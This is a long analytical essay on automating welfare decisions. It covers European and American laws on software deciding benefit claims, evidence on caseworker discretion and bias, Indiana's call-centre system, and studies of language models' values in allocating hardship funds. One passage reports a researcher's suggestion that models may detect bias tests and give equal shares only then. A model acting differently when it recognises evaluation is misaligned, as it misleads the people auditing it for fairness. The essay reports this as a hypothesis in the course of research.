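| United States, food aid | No final decision on eligibility | Left to public employees |

Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretionary power nor a margin of appreciation", in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a vague legal condition applies, with only limited court review. Agencies have barely used the rule. Examples include notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration.

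Social benefits come under section 31a of a separate code, SGB X. An agency can automate a decision if there is "no reason for the individual case to be handled by public officials". It must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would not pick up. The difference goes back to the drafting of Germany's general procedure act, when the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own codes. A 2016 tax reform then introduced full automation, and legislators added versions of the provision to the other two codes.

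The welfare rule is therefore looser than the general one, even though a wrong decision about benefits can leave someone without money for food. The section does not explicitly treat every discretionary decision as a reason for an official to step in, although an agency could reasonably read it that way. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see the looser wording as an advantage because officials can adapt it as technology improves.

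Discretion can also disappear in a particular case. German lawyers say it is "reduced to zero" when only one choice would be lawful, and some scholars think software may then decide. The case is harder when an agency binds itself by internal guidelines, for instance by always cutting benefit by 10 per cent for a first missed interview. The law still gives officials a choice, but the agency has made it in advance. Under an explicit rule for similar situations, Norway's welfare agency may not automate decisions that rest on discretionary conditions unless the outcome is beyond doubt.

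Finland's law on automated decisions took effect on 1 May 2023, with 18 months for agencies to adapt existing systems, according to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the pension insurer Varma. The amended Administrative Procedure Act, published by Finlex (2003), lets software decide a case only if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already dealt with the parts that do. Agencies may not use machine learning to make these decisions. Each decision must state that it was automated. Unless it grants what the person asked for, they must be able to ask the authority to correct it free of charge, and software may not decide the correction request.

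Since July 2018, Sweden's administrative procedure act has allowed decisions to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The act sets no special limits on automation, though officials must still follow the general rules on fairness and giving reasons. Estonia has legislated area by area, and its unemployment insurance fund may decide claims without direct involvement by its staff.

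Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows the minister's decisions on benefits to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". American law is more restrictive for some programmes. States must use public employees hired on merit to interview food aid applicants and decide whether they qualify, and federal law also requires merit-based staffing for unemployment insurance. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their staff make the final decision on food aid, which is a legal requirement as well as a safeguard.

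Nearly all these restrictions concern decisions that software makes alone. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, describes the alternative, in which the system drafts a decision and an official checks, completes and issues it. An agency could use a language model this way for discretionary decisions too, and German law does little to prevent it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept the recommendation.

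The EU's Court of Justice has partly closed this gap. In a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, it held that a score counts as an automated decision if a bank's refusal of credit depends heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that caseworkers almost always follow might itself count as the decision. A claimant would struggle to prove this, since she rarely knows how often her caseworker disagrees with the software. European data protection authorities similarly count human oversight only if the person has the "authority and competence to change the decision".

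### Whether the laws follow the traditions

National rules on automating discretion mostly don't follow welfare traditions. Britain's rules fit the prediction for a liberal welfare state, but those for American food aid contradict it. Sweden and Finland have similar welfare states and share much of their administrative law, yet Sweden sets no special limits on automation and Finland sets strict ones. Germany has two rules for the same kind of official act, and Bavaria has added a third. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the ban on automating discretion and instead requires regular checks of the algorithms and a person to provide advice and hearings.

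The Finnish legal scholar Markku Suksi groups Sweden and Germany as relaxed about automated decisions, and Finland and France as strict. Mäntylä and colleagues support his view that these attitudes do not follow the usual families of legal culture. Germany's general rule does not fit the relaxed group well, since it excludes discretion much as Finland's does, but its benefits code fits better. Hungary, which has a different history from both Germany and Finland, also bars software from cases that need individual judgment, but its remedies are weaker. People there can have an automated decision re-examined but cannot appeal against it, a restriction that would be unconstitutional in Finland.

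Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that legal culture still matters but that European influence matters more. European influence may explain why countries have come to protect similar things, such as human oversight, which the EU's AI Act also requires for high-risk systems. It can't explain why Sweden and Finland differ, because the same EU law applies to both. Finland's rule on officials' personal liability explains that difference better. American staffing rules, similarly, began as a defence against political patronage, decades before anyone proposed automating the work.

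So a designer can't infer from a country's welfare tradition whether software may decide a claim there. The courts may not have clarified the law either. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, who led a 2024 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, found that courts were largely absent from overseeing digital administration in the Nordic and Baltic countries, where ombudsmen have taken the lead.

### Equal treatment and the argument for fixed rules

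The main argument for removing discretion has three premises:

1. Two claimants whose situations are the same in every respect that matters legally should get the same decision.
2. Caseworkers with discretion often decide such claims differently.
3. Software that applies a written rule always gives the same answer to the same facts.

An agency should therefore replace caseworkers' discretion with a rule that software applies. According to Weitzenboeck, Norwegian officials' main grounds for full automation include equal treatment, efficiency and fewer errors. The drafters of Finland's law also argued that automation could promote equality. A public rule also makes decisions more predictable. Maria can find out before the interview whether her reason will count, and a campaigner who thinks the rule is too harsh can attack it openly.

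The argument is weak because its first premise is about people's situations, while its third is about the facts in the file. Suppose 1,000 claimants miss an interview and 600 of them have a good reason. The software accepts only a medical certificate, which 400 of the 600 can provide and nobody else can. It applies this rule consistently and wrongly penalises the other 200. Caseworkers who hear each explanation and misjudge 15 per cent of them at random would make 150 mistakes, including 90 wrongful penalties. They would be more accurate but would treat people less equally, because two people with the same excuse might get different decisions.

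A supporter of automation can reply that this is merely a bad rule, and that adding "emergency care of a relative" would fix much of it. The reply is often right. Where entitlement depends on a few facts the agency can record, as with child benefit or a basic pension, a good rule should do better than caseworkers on both counts. The reply is less convincing for "good reason", because legislators chose that phrase to cover reasons they couldn't list.

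The argument also supports rules more than it supports machines, since an agency could give its caseworkers the same rule. Software adds a guarantee that nobody will depart from the rule. That guarantee is valuable when staff are prejudiced, but it did not help people in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where the rule itself was unlawful.

### Unforeseen cases and the argument for judgment

The argument for keeping discretion starts from the limits of legislation. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a ban on vehicles in a park. Its author was thinking of cars and buses, and probably never considered a child's electric toy car. The argument then runs as follows:

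1. Legislators cannot foresee every situation to which a rule will apply.
2. In an unforeseen situation, following the rule can defeat its purpose.
3. A person who hears the case and understands the purpose can notice this and choose differently.

Penalties for missed interviews are meant to keep people in touch with the employment office. Cutting Maria's benefit because she was waiting for an ambulance does not serve that purpose, so somebody in the agency should have the power to decide whether to cut it.

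Opponents answer that the same power lets an official help a claimant he likes and punish one he doesn't. They can add that the premises justify discretion only for unusual cases, so software could decide the rest. Section 31a of the German social benefits code divides the work in roughly this way. But somebody has to recognise that a case is unusual. German tax returns have a section where taxpayers can ask for an official to look at their case, while the benefits code doesn't specify how a claimant can ask. People who are ill or struggle with forms may be the least likely to ask.

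A language model can read Maria's letter and identify an emergency that the form didn't cover, whereas a rules engine can't recognise a reason that its designers left out. The third premise was in effect written for a world where only people could recognise such reasons, so the objection that machines are too rigid to have discretion is much weaker now than when Lipsky or Bovens and Zouridis were writing.

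Accountability is a better reason for keeping the choice with a person. If two sanctions are both lawful, a tribunal has no correct answer to check the decision against, so the claimant's protection depends on somebody giving honest reasons and answering for them. A language model can write fluent reasons that had little to do with what produced its recommendation. Officials do this too, but a superior can question them and a court can hold them liable. This supports letting a model find the unusual cases and apply phrases such as "good reason", subject to full review, while an official chooses the size of the cut.

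### Differing officials and identical mistakes

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that a public agency needs officials with different moral outlooks, and that a workforce with only one outlook would be worse even if that outlook were reasonable. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he spent eight months working as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. He argues that public service has to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, and that no fixed ranking of these aims is right for every case. Under daily pressure, however, staff tend to narrow their view. Some become indifferent processors of files, some caregivers who do too much for a few people, and others enforcers who look for cheats. If they work side by side, they can challenge one another's blind spots.

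Maria, however, meets only one official. If she gets the enforcer, his kinder colleague is of little use to her unless the two discuss her case. Zacka's argument is therefore strongest for offices where staff talk to one another, but the overloaded offices Lipsky describes seldom have time for that. An agency could try to imitate the mixture of officials by instructing several copies of a language model to review a file from different points of view, and sending the case to a person when their conclusions differ. But copies of one model may all miss the same things, whatever their instructions.

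In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not always a serious wrong, but that excluding someone from a whole range of opportunities without adequate justification is. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason does limited harm if other employers judge differently. If they all use the same system, they share the mistake, and it can exclude her everywhere. Creel and Hellman suggest making systems more varied or adding some randomness.

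If caseworkers err independently 15 per cent of the time, a claimant who misses two interviews for a good reason has about a 2 per cent chance (0.15 × 0.15) of being wrongly penalised both times. If the claimant can't get a certificate, the software would penalise them every time. The figure for real caseworkers would be higher than 2 per cent, because they share prejudices and read one another's notes.

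Unlike a job market, a benefit agency was always the only source of what it provides, and it is supposed to apply one standard to everyone. Randomness would be a poor remedy here, since a person with a legal right to a payment shouldn't need luck to get it. But the concern about relying on one model still applies. Before automation, a claimant refused by one official could apply again, ask for a review or try another benefit, and each time somebody new might see what the last person had missed. If one model reads all those files, she loses these second chances without any change in the law.

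Finland's ban on automating requests for correction preserves one of them. The ban would do less good if the official handling Maria's request first read the same model's summary of her case.

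## How caseworkers use their discretion

The caseworker who decides whether to penalise Maria for her missed interview may be applying his country's idea of fairness, the view most voters hold, or a view of his own. An agency that trains software on past decisions needs to know which, because the software will learn whatever values produced them. If officials follow a national tradition, they are likely to agree with one another and differ from officials abroad. If they follow public opinion, they are likely to decide as ordinary people would in the same case. If they follow their own convictions, two officials in the same office may treat the same claimant differently.

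Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short descriptions of invented clients whose details researchers vary, as in the earlier surveys of public opinion.

### Unable or unwilling to comply

In 2018, researchers in Norway gave 925 officials in 107 local welfare offices the case of Daniel, a 21-year-old on social assistance who stays up late playing games and keeps missing his job-search course. Some officials read that he found the course boring, and others that he was afraid of being around people he didn't know. Of those who read about boredom, 80 per cent would have cut his benefit, compared with 37 per cent of those who read about anxiety.

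Norwegian officials have instructions to consider whether a claimant was unable or unwilling to comply, which may explain much of this gap. But the public draws the same distinction when it considers how much control a claimant had, one of the CARIN criteria. The experiment can't show whether officials were following the law or a moral view they share with the public, because both favour the anxious Daniel.

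The officials' own beliefs mattered too, mainly in the anxious case. Officials rated how often they found clients dishonest, manipulative, stubborn or unpredictable, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). An official with the average score of 1.75 had about a 36 per cent chance of sanctioning the anxious Daniel, compared with 47 per cent for one who scored 2.4, one standard deviation higher. Officials with a low opinion of clients were also more likely to attribute his absence to a lack of will, even when they had read about his anxiety. They seem to have applied the same test as their colleagues but disagreed about the facts.

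Officials' feelings about clients, as opposed to their beliefs, had no clear effect on sanctions, and neither did the officials' gender, caseload, experience or training in social work. The researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so something else about the suspicious officials may explain why they were harsher. Welfare staff may also be reluctant to say in a survey that their clients lie, which would make the effect of suspicion look smaller than it is.

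Offices differed as well. The researchers' statistical model explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in decisions, and 38.3 per cent once they included each official's office. More than half of that increase could be chance, because adding a hundred or so offices to a model of about 900 answers improves its fit even if the offices are all alike. Håvold, who put a single case to eight Norwegian offices, cites earlier research that found some offices adapted their help to the individual, as social workers do, while others concentrated on legal rights.

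Blame does not always lead to harsher treatment. Halling, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deservingness at the Frontline*, presented 1,050 Danish caseworkers with a client who had caught COVID-19, either through his own behaviour or through bad luck. Caseworkers held him much more responsible if he had brought the illness on himself, but they were no more inclined to sanction him and no less inclined to help.

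The two experiments may differ because officials act on blame mainly when it is relevant to the decision they are making. Whether Daniel was bored or afraid affects whether he could have attended the course, but how the Danish client became infected does not affect whether he is now too ill to work. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and Halling and colleagues conclude only that something other than deservingness guides how caseworkers prioritise sick people.

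### Officials and the public facing the same choice

In *Differentiation or Discrimination?*, Dietrich, Jankowski and colleagues (2023) asked 1,937 German adults to choose which of two welfare recipients should get an advance now to repair a broken refrigerator and which should wait four weeks. Both recipients qualified, but the office could pay only one immediately. Of the respondents, 1,336 said they worked in the private sector and 352 in the public sector. Each made eight such choices between invented recipients, who varied in age, gender, nationality, education, household, length of unemployment, reason for losing their job, and cooperation with the office.

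The researchers found no substantial difference between the two groups, although they had expected public-sector workers to pay more attention to need and less to nationality. Both groups tended to put single parents and families with three children first, and people without children last. Both favoured recipients who had lost their jobs through an accident or a bankruptcy over those who had resigned or been dismissed for wrongdoing. They also rewarded cooperation with the office. Both slightly favoured Germans and disadvantaged Syrians, although German law forbids officials to discriminate by ethnic origin.

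This is weaker evidence about caseworkers than it appears, because a public-sector worker could be a teacher or a police officer, and a group of 352 may be too small to detect modest differences. Dietrich and colleagues came closer to studying future caseworkers by surveying 510 public administration students and 127 social work students, along with 716 students from a general university. The administration students slightly favoured Germans over Syrians, as the general public did, while the social work students favoured Syrians. Social work students also judged recipients less harshly for having resigned or been dismissed than the general university students did. The profession an agency recruits from may therefore matter more than the fact that its staff work for the state.

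In 2017 and 2018, a researcher interviewed 28 advisers at three German jobcentres, in most cases after watching them meet a client. Advisers decide how many job applications a client must make each month. One asked for between two and six, depending on how many suitable jobs there were nearby. When advisers thought a client was unmotivated, they monitored the client more closely and spelled out the threat of sanctions. They often dropped the job-search requirement for people who were ill or had little hope of finding work.

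So far, these advisers sound much like the public, which also cares about effort and control. But they also considered whether help was likely to work, which CARIN leaves out. One adviser offering intensive support looked for clients who were willing to change and had a realistic chance of getting an ordinary job. The Austrian employment service reasoned similarly when it planned to withhold its most expensive training from people with poor prospects. Anyone with a limited budget has a reason to think this way, whatever their country's welfare tradition.

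The researcher found no consistent sign that need, gratitude or identity affected the advisers' decisions, but the advisers did infer a lot from clients' appearance. One adviser suspected clients of having undeclared income if they had an expensive-looking watch or a new hairstyle every day, and sent them on short courses to test their willingness to work. In the agency's records, these referrals could look the same as referrals for people who needed training.

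### Ethnic minorities and sanctions

Unequal treatment of minorities is the clearest case of officials departing from the law. The best-known evidence is a Florida experiment that Schram, Soss and colleagues reported in *Deciding to discipline* (2009), in which welfare case managers decided whether to sanction invented clients. A discrediting detail in the client's description, such as an earlier sanction, made the managers more likely to recommend sanctioning black and Latina clients, but not white clients.

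Results from the field pointed in the same direction and were statistically significant, according to The Society Pages, a social science website. The state's records consistently supported the finding about black clients but gave mixed support for the one about Latina clients. *Race and the Local Politics of Punishment* (Fording, Soss and Schram, 2011), a later study of administrative records, found that the effect of race on sanctions varied greatly with the client's other characteristics, local politics and how much control states gave local officials.

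If prejudice contributed to an earlier sanction, a later official who has no prejudice can pass on its effect by treating the record as a neutral account of the client's behavior. The Florida experiment suggests that officials may also add to this effect by counting the same record more heavily against a black client.

Two teams of researchers have repeated the Florida experiment in Nordic countries, with different results. *Protected against all odds?* (Gschwind, Ratzmann and Beste, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Pedersen and colleagues in which Danish caseworkers were more likely to sanction a client whose name suggested Middle Eastern origins. Pedersen's team also examined sanction records and found that employment agencies with a high share of foreign-born clients imposed more sanctions. Those records alone would be weak evidence of discrimination, because they don't show which clients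 the agencies sanctioned, and areas with many immigrants may differ in other ways, such as the supply of jobs. The experiment makes prejudice a more likely explanation. But Terum and colleagues found no corresponding effect in a similar experiment in Norway, also published in 2018.

In Germany, immigrants were sanctioned less often than other claimants. Gschwind and colleagues linked survey answers to the benefit records of people on means-tested unemployment assistance between 2006 and 2014, for a total of about 22,600 observations. In the year after their interview, 7 per cent of people born in Germany received a sanction, compared with 5 per cent of those born abroad. Among people with similar households, education and motivation to work, immigrants who had arrived less than five years earlier had a risk about 3 percentage points lower than people born in Germany, a gap equal to roughly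 half the average risk. Longer-settled immigrants had about the same risk as people born in Germany.

Nora Ratzmann interviewed 55 jobcentre staff, mostly in Berlin in 2016 and 2017. Several thought that newcomers needed time to learn how the system worked, and that refugees deserved help because they had been forced to leave home. One adviser avoided sanctioning anyone with a good explanation and described this as "operating at the margins of legality". About a fifth of the staff repeated stereotypes of eastern Europeans as welfare tourists or sham entrepreneurs.

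That hostility did not show up in the sanction figures, where no nationality had a significantly higher risk of being sanctioned than people born in Germany. But it may have affected claimants in other ways. Ratzmann watched an adviser interview a Polish woman whose account of her work history became confused because she struggled with German. The adviser decided the case needed further investigation, which would delay or burden the claimant without being recorded as a sanction.

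Gschwind and colleagues attribute the leniency towards newcomers to Germany's conservative-corporatist tradition, in which officials care about past contributions and about whether people control their situation. But newcomers have contributed little, which should make officials harsher, and have little control over their prospects, which should make officials more lenient. The researchers acknowledged before the analysis that either outcome was possible, so the result is compatible with their theory but hardly tests it.

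Immigrants may also simply have broken fewer conditions. The records show how many people were sanctioned, but not how many broke a condition. An immigrant who spends the year in a language course, for example, may get fewer job offers and so have fewer chances to refuse one. The difference for newcomers was also not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the smallest cuts, of 10 per cent.

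### Chance assignment to strict and lenient examiners

In vignette studies, officials say what they would do in hypothetical cases. Their real decisions are harder to compare, because an official who refuses many claims may be strict or may have received weak ones. Economists can tell which explanation is right if an office assigns files more or less at random. With enough files, each official then receives a similar mix of claims, so a large difference in approval rates must come from the officials.

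The method begins by measuring each official's leniency, usually as the share of other people's claims that he approves. The applicant's own result is left out so that it can't influence the measure. Researchers then compare what later happens to people who drew lenient and strict officials. The effect of getting the benefit is

effect = difference in later outcomes / difference in approval rates.

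In an invented example, strict examiners approve 30 of every 100 applicants and lenient ones approve 50. Two years later, 36 of every 100 applicants assessed by strict examiners have jobs, compared with 30 of every 100 assessed by lenient ones. The lenient group has 20 more awards and 6 fewer people in work per 100 applicants, so the benefit reduced employment by 6/20, or 30 percentage points, among people whose result depended on the examiner. This estimate doesn't cover applicants whom every examiner would approve or every examiner would refuse.

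Maestas, Mullen and Strand applied this method to American disability insurance in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013). They estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants, admission to the programme could depend on which examiner they were assigned. Without the benefit, the employment rate of these applicants two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher. The effect ranged from nothing for those with more severe impairments to about 50 points for those with less severe ones.

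Examiners applying the same law disagreed about many applicants, and the study can't show which examiners were right. Lenient examiners probably awarded benefits to some people who could work. But a person can do some work and still meet the legal definition of disability, and people who have lost their claim and have no income may take a job that damages their health.

*Family Welfare Cultures* (2014), by Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad, studied Norway, where people refused disability insurance can appeal and the appeals office assigns their cases to judges at random. The judges work from written files and never meet the applicants, so their appearance or accent can't influence the decision. Some judges were still systematically more lenient than others. If a parent won an appeal because of a lenient judge, the chance that an adult child would also receive disability insurance rose by 6 percentage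 points within five years and by 12 points within ten.

The children may have learned how to apply, come to see the benefit as a normal source of income, or discovered that they had a valid claim. The figures alone don't show whether the increase was harmful. But one judge's leniency can affect a family for a decade, which makes it harder to dismiss differences between officials as noise that averages out.

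The method usually assumes that a lenient official would approve everyone a strict official would, plus some others. This assumption can be wrong in a way that matters for software. One official may be lenient about back pain and strict about depression, while a colleague is the reverse. The two could each approve 40 per cent of claims and still disagree about a large share of them, so an agency that checked its staff for consistency by comparing overall approval rates could miss most of the inconsistency.

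### Indiana without assigned caseworkers

Caseworkers also use their discretion to help people complete a claim, for example by phoning about a missing payslip instead of closing the case. Indiana removed much of this help in 2007, after awarding IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP (food aid), TANF (cash assistance for poor families) and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

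Until then, each local caseworker had looked after a set group of families. Under the new system, people applied online or through a call centre, staff took tasks from a computerised queue, and callers reached a different person each time. State employees still made the final decisions on eligibility. The governor had promised lower costs, better service and less fraud. State officials worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and clients encouraged dishonesty. They had some reason to worry, because one caseworker had conspired with members of a church congregation to steal $62,000 in benefits.

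The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state stopped the expansion in January 2009. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) could therefore compare those counties with most of the ones that had kept their caseworkers, using records of nearly three million recipients. Enrolment in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. One year after the change, the automated counties had 15 per cent fewer recipients of food aid, 24 per cent fewer of cash assistance and 4 per cent fewer of Medicaid than if they had kept pace with the others. Indiana cancelled the contract at the end of 2009, but four years later Medicaid enrolment in those counties was still 2 per cent lower.

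The three programmes differ in how often people have to prove that they still qualify. Families on cash assistance renewed every six months and reported every change of income in between, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. Families on cash assistance were also poorer on average and might have coped less well with a call centre. To separate these explanations, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the change. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 per cent in cash assistance and 4.2 per cent in food aid, but hardly at all in Medicaid. Because these were the same people, the difference came mostly from the renewal rules.

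The system affected new applicants and existing recipients in opposite ways. In the automated counties, new recipients of food aid had incomes 8.9 per cent lower than expected without the system, which suggests that the hassle mostly discouraged better-off applicants. But people who left the programme were also poorer, by 7.9 per cent, and more often disabled, so at renewal the system was removing those who needed help most. The American office closures described earlier, by contrast, had deterred many needy people from applying.

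Staff often interpreted a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and a single missing document could end a claim. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned to explain and lost her benefits anyway. An assigned caseworker would probably have known about her illness.

Indiana's experience is not a fair test of automation in general, because call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered and nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing by early 2009. Wu and Meyer can't separate the damage done by these failures from the effect of losing a familiar caseworker. A language model that answered immediately and explained which document was missing might have prevented some of the losses. More recent trials have given caseworkers a chatbot to consult instead of replacing them. Still,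 Indiana had treated caseworkers' personal knowledge of families as a fraud risk without putting a value on the errors that knowledge prevented.

### Limits of the comparison between countries

These studies can't be used to rank countries by how severe their caseworkers are, because researchers in each country asked different people to make different decisions. Eighty per cent of the Norwegian officials would have sanctioned a bored young man, which doesn't fit the image of a gentle Nordic welfare state, but this doesn't show that they are harsher than caseworkers elsewhere.

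| Country | Who answered | What they decided | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 925 welfare officials | Whether to cut social assistance | The reason for missing a course |
| Denmark | 1,050 caseworkers | Whether to help or sanction a sick client | How he caught COVID-19 |
| Sweden | 910 social workers | Whether an applicant qualified for social assistance | The gender and ethnicity suggested by the name |
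| Germany | 1,937 adults and 1,353 students | Who should get an advance first | Eight characteristics |
| United States | Case managers in Florida | Whether to sanction a welfare client | Ethnicity and discrediting details |

The Swedish experiment, *Gender and ethnicity in social assistance assessments of single applicants*, concerned applicants with substance abuse problems. A social worker who would accept such an application might still sanction Daniel. In the German study, one of the two recipients always got the money, so respondents could not be severe by refusing both.

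Caseworkers in different countries also work under different laws. Norwegian social assistance law contains more clauses allowing officials to excuse a breach than comparable laws elsewhere in Europe, so a Norwegian and a German caseworker who gave different answers might both be following the law. Ethnic categories don't transfer easily between countries either. In *Does Ethnicity Affect Allocation of Unemployment-Related Benefits to Job Center Clients?*, Esmark and Liengaard (2022) asked Danish caseworkers to assess a client called either Jesper or Ahmed. They point out that European disputes are largely about whether people are seen as Western or non-Western, with religion as a major marker, and don't correspond closely to American ideas of race.

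The Danish and Norwegian versions of the Florida experiment come closest to a proper comparison, because they used a similar design in two countries with similar welfare systems. Only the Danish one found discrimination. Either officials in the two countries really differ despite their shared welfare tradition, or chance and small differences in design can change the result. Both possibilities count against using one country's study to predict how officials in another will behave.

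The evidence for a distinct national tradition among caseworkers is therefore weak. There is better evidence that many officials share the public's view that people who can't comply should be treated leniently and those who won't should be treated strictly. When it is unclear whether someone can't or won't comply, officials' own beliefs and profession, and perhaps the office they work in, affect the decision.

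### Past decisions as lessons for a model

If an agency trained a model on ten years of sanction decisions to predict what an official would have done, the model would learn some lawful judgment, such as sparing people who are too ill to attend a course. It would also learn national and local habits and the effects of prejudice. The records don't show whether a decision came from lawful judgment, habit or prejudice. Among the 37 per cent of Norwegian officials who would have sanctioned Daniel, some may have reasonably thought that a person with his mild anxiety could attend a course, while others may have assumed that claimants lie.

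The best argument for training a model on past decisions is that it can average out officials' individual quirks. If the model always chose the more common decision in the Norwegian experiment, it would sanction the bored Daniel and never the anxious one. An anxious claimant's outcome would no longer depend on which official handled the case. Where officials differ for purely personal reasons, this could make decisions fairer and more consistent.

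The same procedure can turn a small shared bias into a large one. In a hypothetical agency, officials sanction 45 per cent of majority clients and 55 per cent of minority clients for the same breach. A model that can distinguish the groups and always chooses the more common decision for each would sanction no majority clients and every minority client. If it reproduced the officials' percentages instead, it would preserve the ten-point gap. Deleting names and nationalities might not solve the problem, because other details, such as an earlier sanction, could reflect the same bias.

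Records also leave out much of what officials know. The German adviser who accepts good explanations may leave no sign that a client ever broke a condition. In Indiana, a claim that ended because the call centre lost a document could look as if the claimant had failed to cooperate. Even careful records usually contain only the decision and a few standard reasons. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), who did fieldwork in Norwegian welfare offices, note in *Detective work and invisible assessments* that researchers still know little about how caseworkers turn the information they receive into an assessment.

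Past decisions are more useful for finding out where officials disagree. An agency could give the same 200 files to ten caseworkers and ask each for a decision and their reasons. If they all excuse a claimant who was in hospital, and tribunals have accepted that excuse, a model can safely learn to do the same. If six would penalise Maria and four would not, their reasons may show that they disagree about how urgently her father needed her, a question of fact that more evidence could settle. They may instead agree on the facts and differ over how much a carer should have to sacrifice to keep an appointment. A six-to-four majority is a poor reason to build the majority's answer into software that will decide every similar case.

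## The values language models bring to welfare judgments

An agency that buys a language model can acquire a set of values with it, even if it never trains the model on its own past decisions. Suppose a hardship fund can make one more payment this month, and two women are equally far behind with the rent. One lost her job when a factory closed, and the other resigned. The agency instructs the model to "recommend the more urgent case" and doesn't mention blame. If the model nearly always recommends the factory worker, it is treating blameless hardship as more urgent, which is a default value the agency didn't specify.

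Researchers look for a language model's default values by giving it many versions of a case and changing one detail at a time, much as they do with vignettes for caseworkers. A single recommendation wouldn't reveal these defaults, because the model might recommend the opposite on a second try.

### Where the defaults come from

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up assumptions from that writing. Some countries contribute far more of it than others. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models estimate the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and the estimates were less accurate for countries that seldom appear in the training text. *DiSCo* (2026) reports that when a prompt named no culture, the United Kingdom and the United States together made up about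 35 per cent of six models' selections. Both results suggest whose circumstances a model is likely to assume when a file leaves them out, although neither concerns benefits.

Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of what raters like. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites a study by Rozado, who gave political questionnaires to 24 conversational systems in 2024. Systems with this training leaned left, while models without it did not answer consistently. Some developers also write rules, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, where the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles.

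The agency's instructions come last and mix with the model's earlier defaults instead of replacing them. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026), three models had to divide goods "fairly" among people who valued them differently. The models mostly gave each item to whoever valued it most. They reached 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total benefit, but only 17 to 36 per cent on a measure of whether the division avoided envy between recipients. A standard algorithm scored 86 and 100 per cent on the same two measures. When the researchers dropped the word "fair" and stated the no-envy condition as a mathematical problem, two of the three models met it better. These are older models, but the result is a reason for agencies to be wary of simply telling a model to treat claimants fairly.

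An agency can also add its own values by how it tests a model. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a child welfare project that compared a model's reading of case notes with the progress caseworkers had documented. Agency mandates and provincial policy had shaped what the caseworkers wrote. A model that scored well had therefore matched the agency's idea of progress, which the families might not share.

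### Blame and the $10,000 fund

The test closest to the hardship fund is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026). Martin Lukk of the University of Toronto wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. He then varied the names to suggest different races and genders, which produced 600 appeals. Fourteen models rated single appeals, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the members of a group.

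Each story came in five versions. In one version of a rent appeal, the writer gives no cause for the trouble. In another, the writer was laid off after months of weak sales, and in a third, the writer quit in the hope of finding better work. In the harshest version, the writer was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. The fifth version is the same, except that the writer has started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

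| Comparison | Average gap when dividing $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Outside cause over own choice | $469 |
| Own choice over a stigmatised cause such as drinking | $691 |
| Stigmatised cause with treatment over the same cause without it | $795 |
| Between white claimants and other groups, otherwise identical appeals | $36 |
| Between white claimants and other groups, differing stories | $121 |
| Between men and women, otherwise identical appeals | $25 |
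| Between men and women, differing stories | $102 |

An equal share in a group of five would be $2,000, so the $469 gap is nearly a quarter of that. In all three tasks, the models preferred claimants who were not to blame, which matches the control criterion in CARIN.

The race and gender gaps depended on how obvious the comparison was. When appeals differed only in the name, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the stories differed too, the gaps were three or four times larger. Lukk suggests that models may detect a bias test, or may have learned from similar tests in training. Equal shares may also be the right answer to identical appeals, but that doesn't explain why the gaps widen when the stories differ. An agency that tested its system by changing only the name on a file could miss a bias that appears in ordinary work.

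Large models generally penalised blame more than small ones. On a score that combines the blame effects, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1.30, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 0.46. An agency that switched to a cheaper model might therefore change how much a claimant's past counts against her, even if it kept the same instructions.

One author wrote all the appeals in English, using American names and sums. Lukk leaves open whether the pattern holds in other languages and welfare regimes. The fund also had no legal conditions, which makes it more like a charity than a benefit office. A model that had to apply a statute might or might not give blame less weight.

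Models can also differ in how they respond to need. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people from different countries. Three large commercial models favoured people from low-income countries. Two small open models favoured people from the Global North, whatever the countries' incomes. The models differed in size, training text and later training all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

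In a pilot, the same models received one request at a time and approved every one. Their preferences appeared only when requests competed. Most benefit claims arrive one at a time, and the law doesn't make one claimant's payment depend on another's. The models' default values may therefore matter most where something is scarce, such as training places, housing or investigators' time.

### Tests that change the country or the language

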